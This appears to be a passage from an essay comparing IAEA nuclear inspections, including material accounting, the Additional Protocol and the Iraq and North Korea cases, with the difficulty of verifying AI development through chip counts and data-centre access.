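
The authorities at least knew which cars to test. Nuclear inspectors have to consider that a government may have whole facilities it hasn't declared.

Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it between visits. The basic check is a sum:

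unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships 45 and has 103 at the end. It should have 105, so two kilograms are missing. Part of the gap may be measurement error, but the plant has to explain it. The IAEA can't rule out that someone could make a bomb once they have about eight kilograms of plutonium.

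This method can confirm that a declaration is correct, but it can't find a plant that nobody has declared. Iraq accepted inspections throughout the 1980s, and the IAEA found no diversion of its declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors had visited regularly, but only to check the declared material.

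The IAEA's governing board later confirmed that inspectors should check whether declarations are complete as well as correct. In 1997, it approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it also declare activities such as uranium mining, related research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. The IAEA also uses satellite images and information from other governments.

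Samples had already exposed a false declaration in North Korea in 1992, indicating that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused the special inspection that the IAEA requested, and the IAEA referred the case to the UN Security Council. The inspectors had detected the problem but could not make the government fix it, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

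The IAEA's funding arrangement is worth copying. Its member states pay for inspections through their contributions, so the inspected country doesn't hire its inspectors and can't replace them with a more lenient firm. The IAEA's main tool, accounting for nuclear material, is harder to apply to AI, which has no equivalent of plutonium. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so counting wouldn't reveal the theft.

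Chips are the nearest substitute. Inspectors could count them, meter their electricity and compare the total computing time with the runs in a developer's records. But the same chips can train a model, test it or answer customers, and computing leaves no chemical trace to show which they did. Inspectors would also need access to the data centres. Most are outside the EU, and the AI Office has no power to enter even those inside it when it supervises a general-purpose model.
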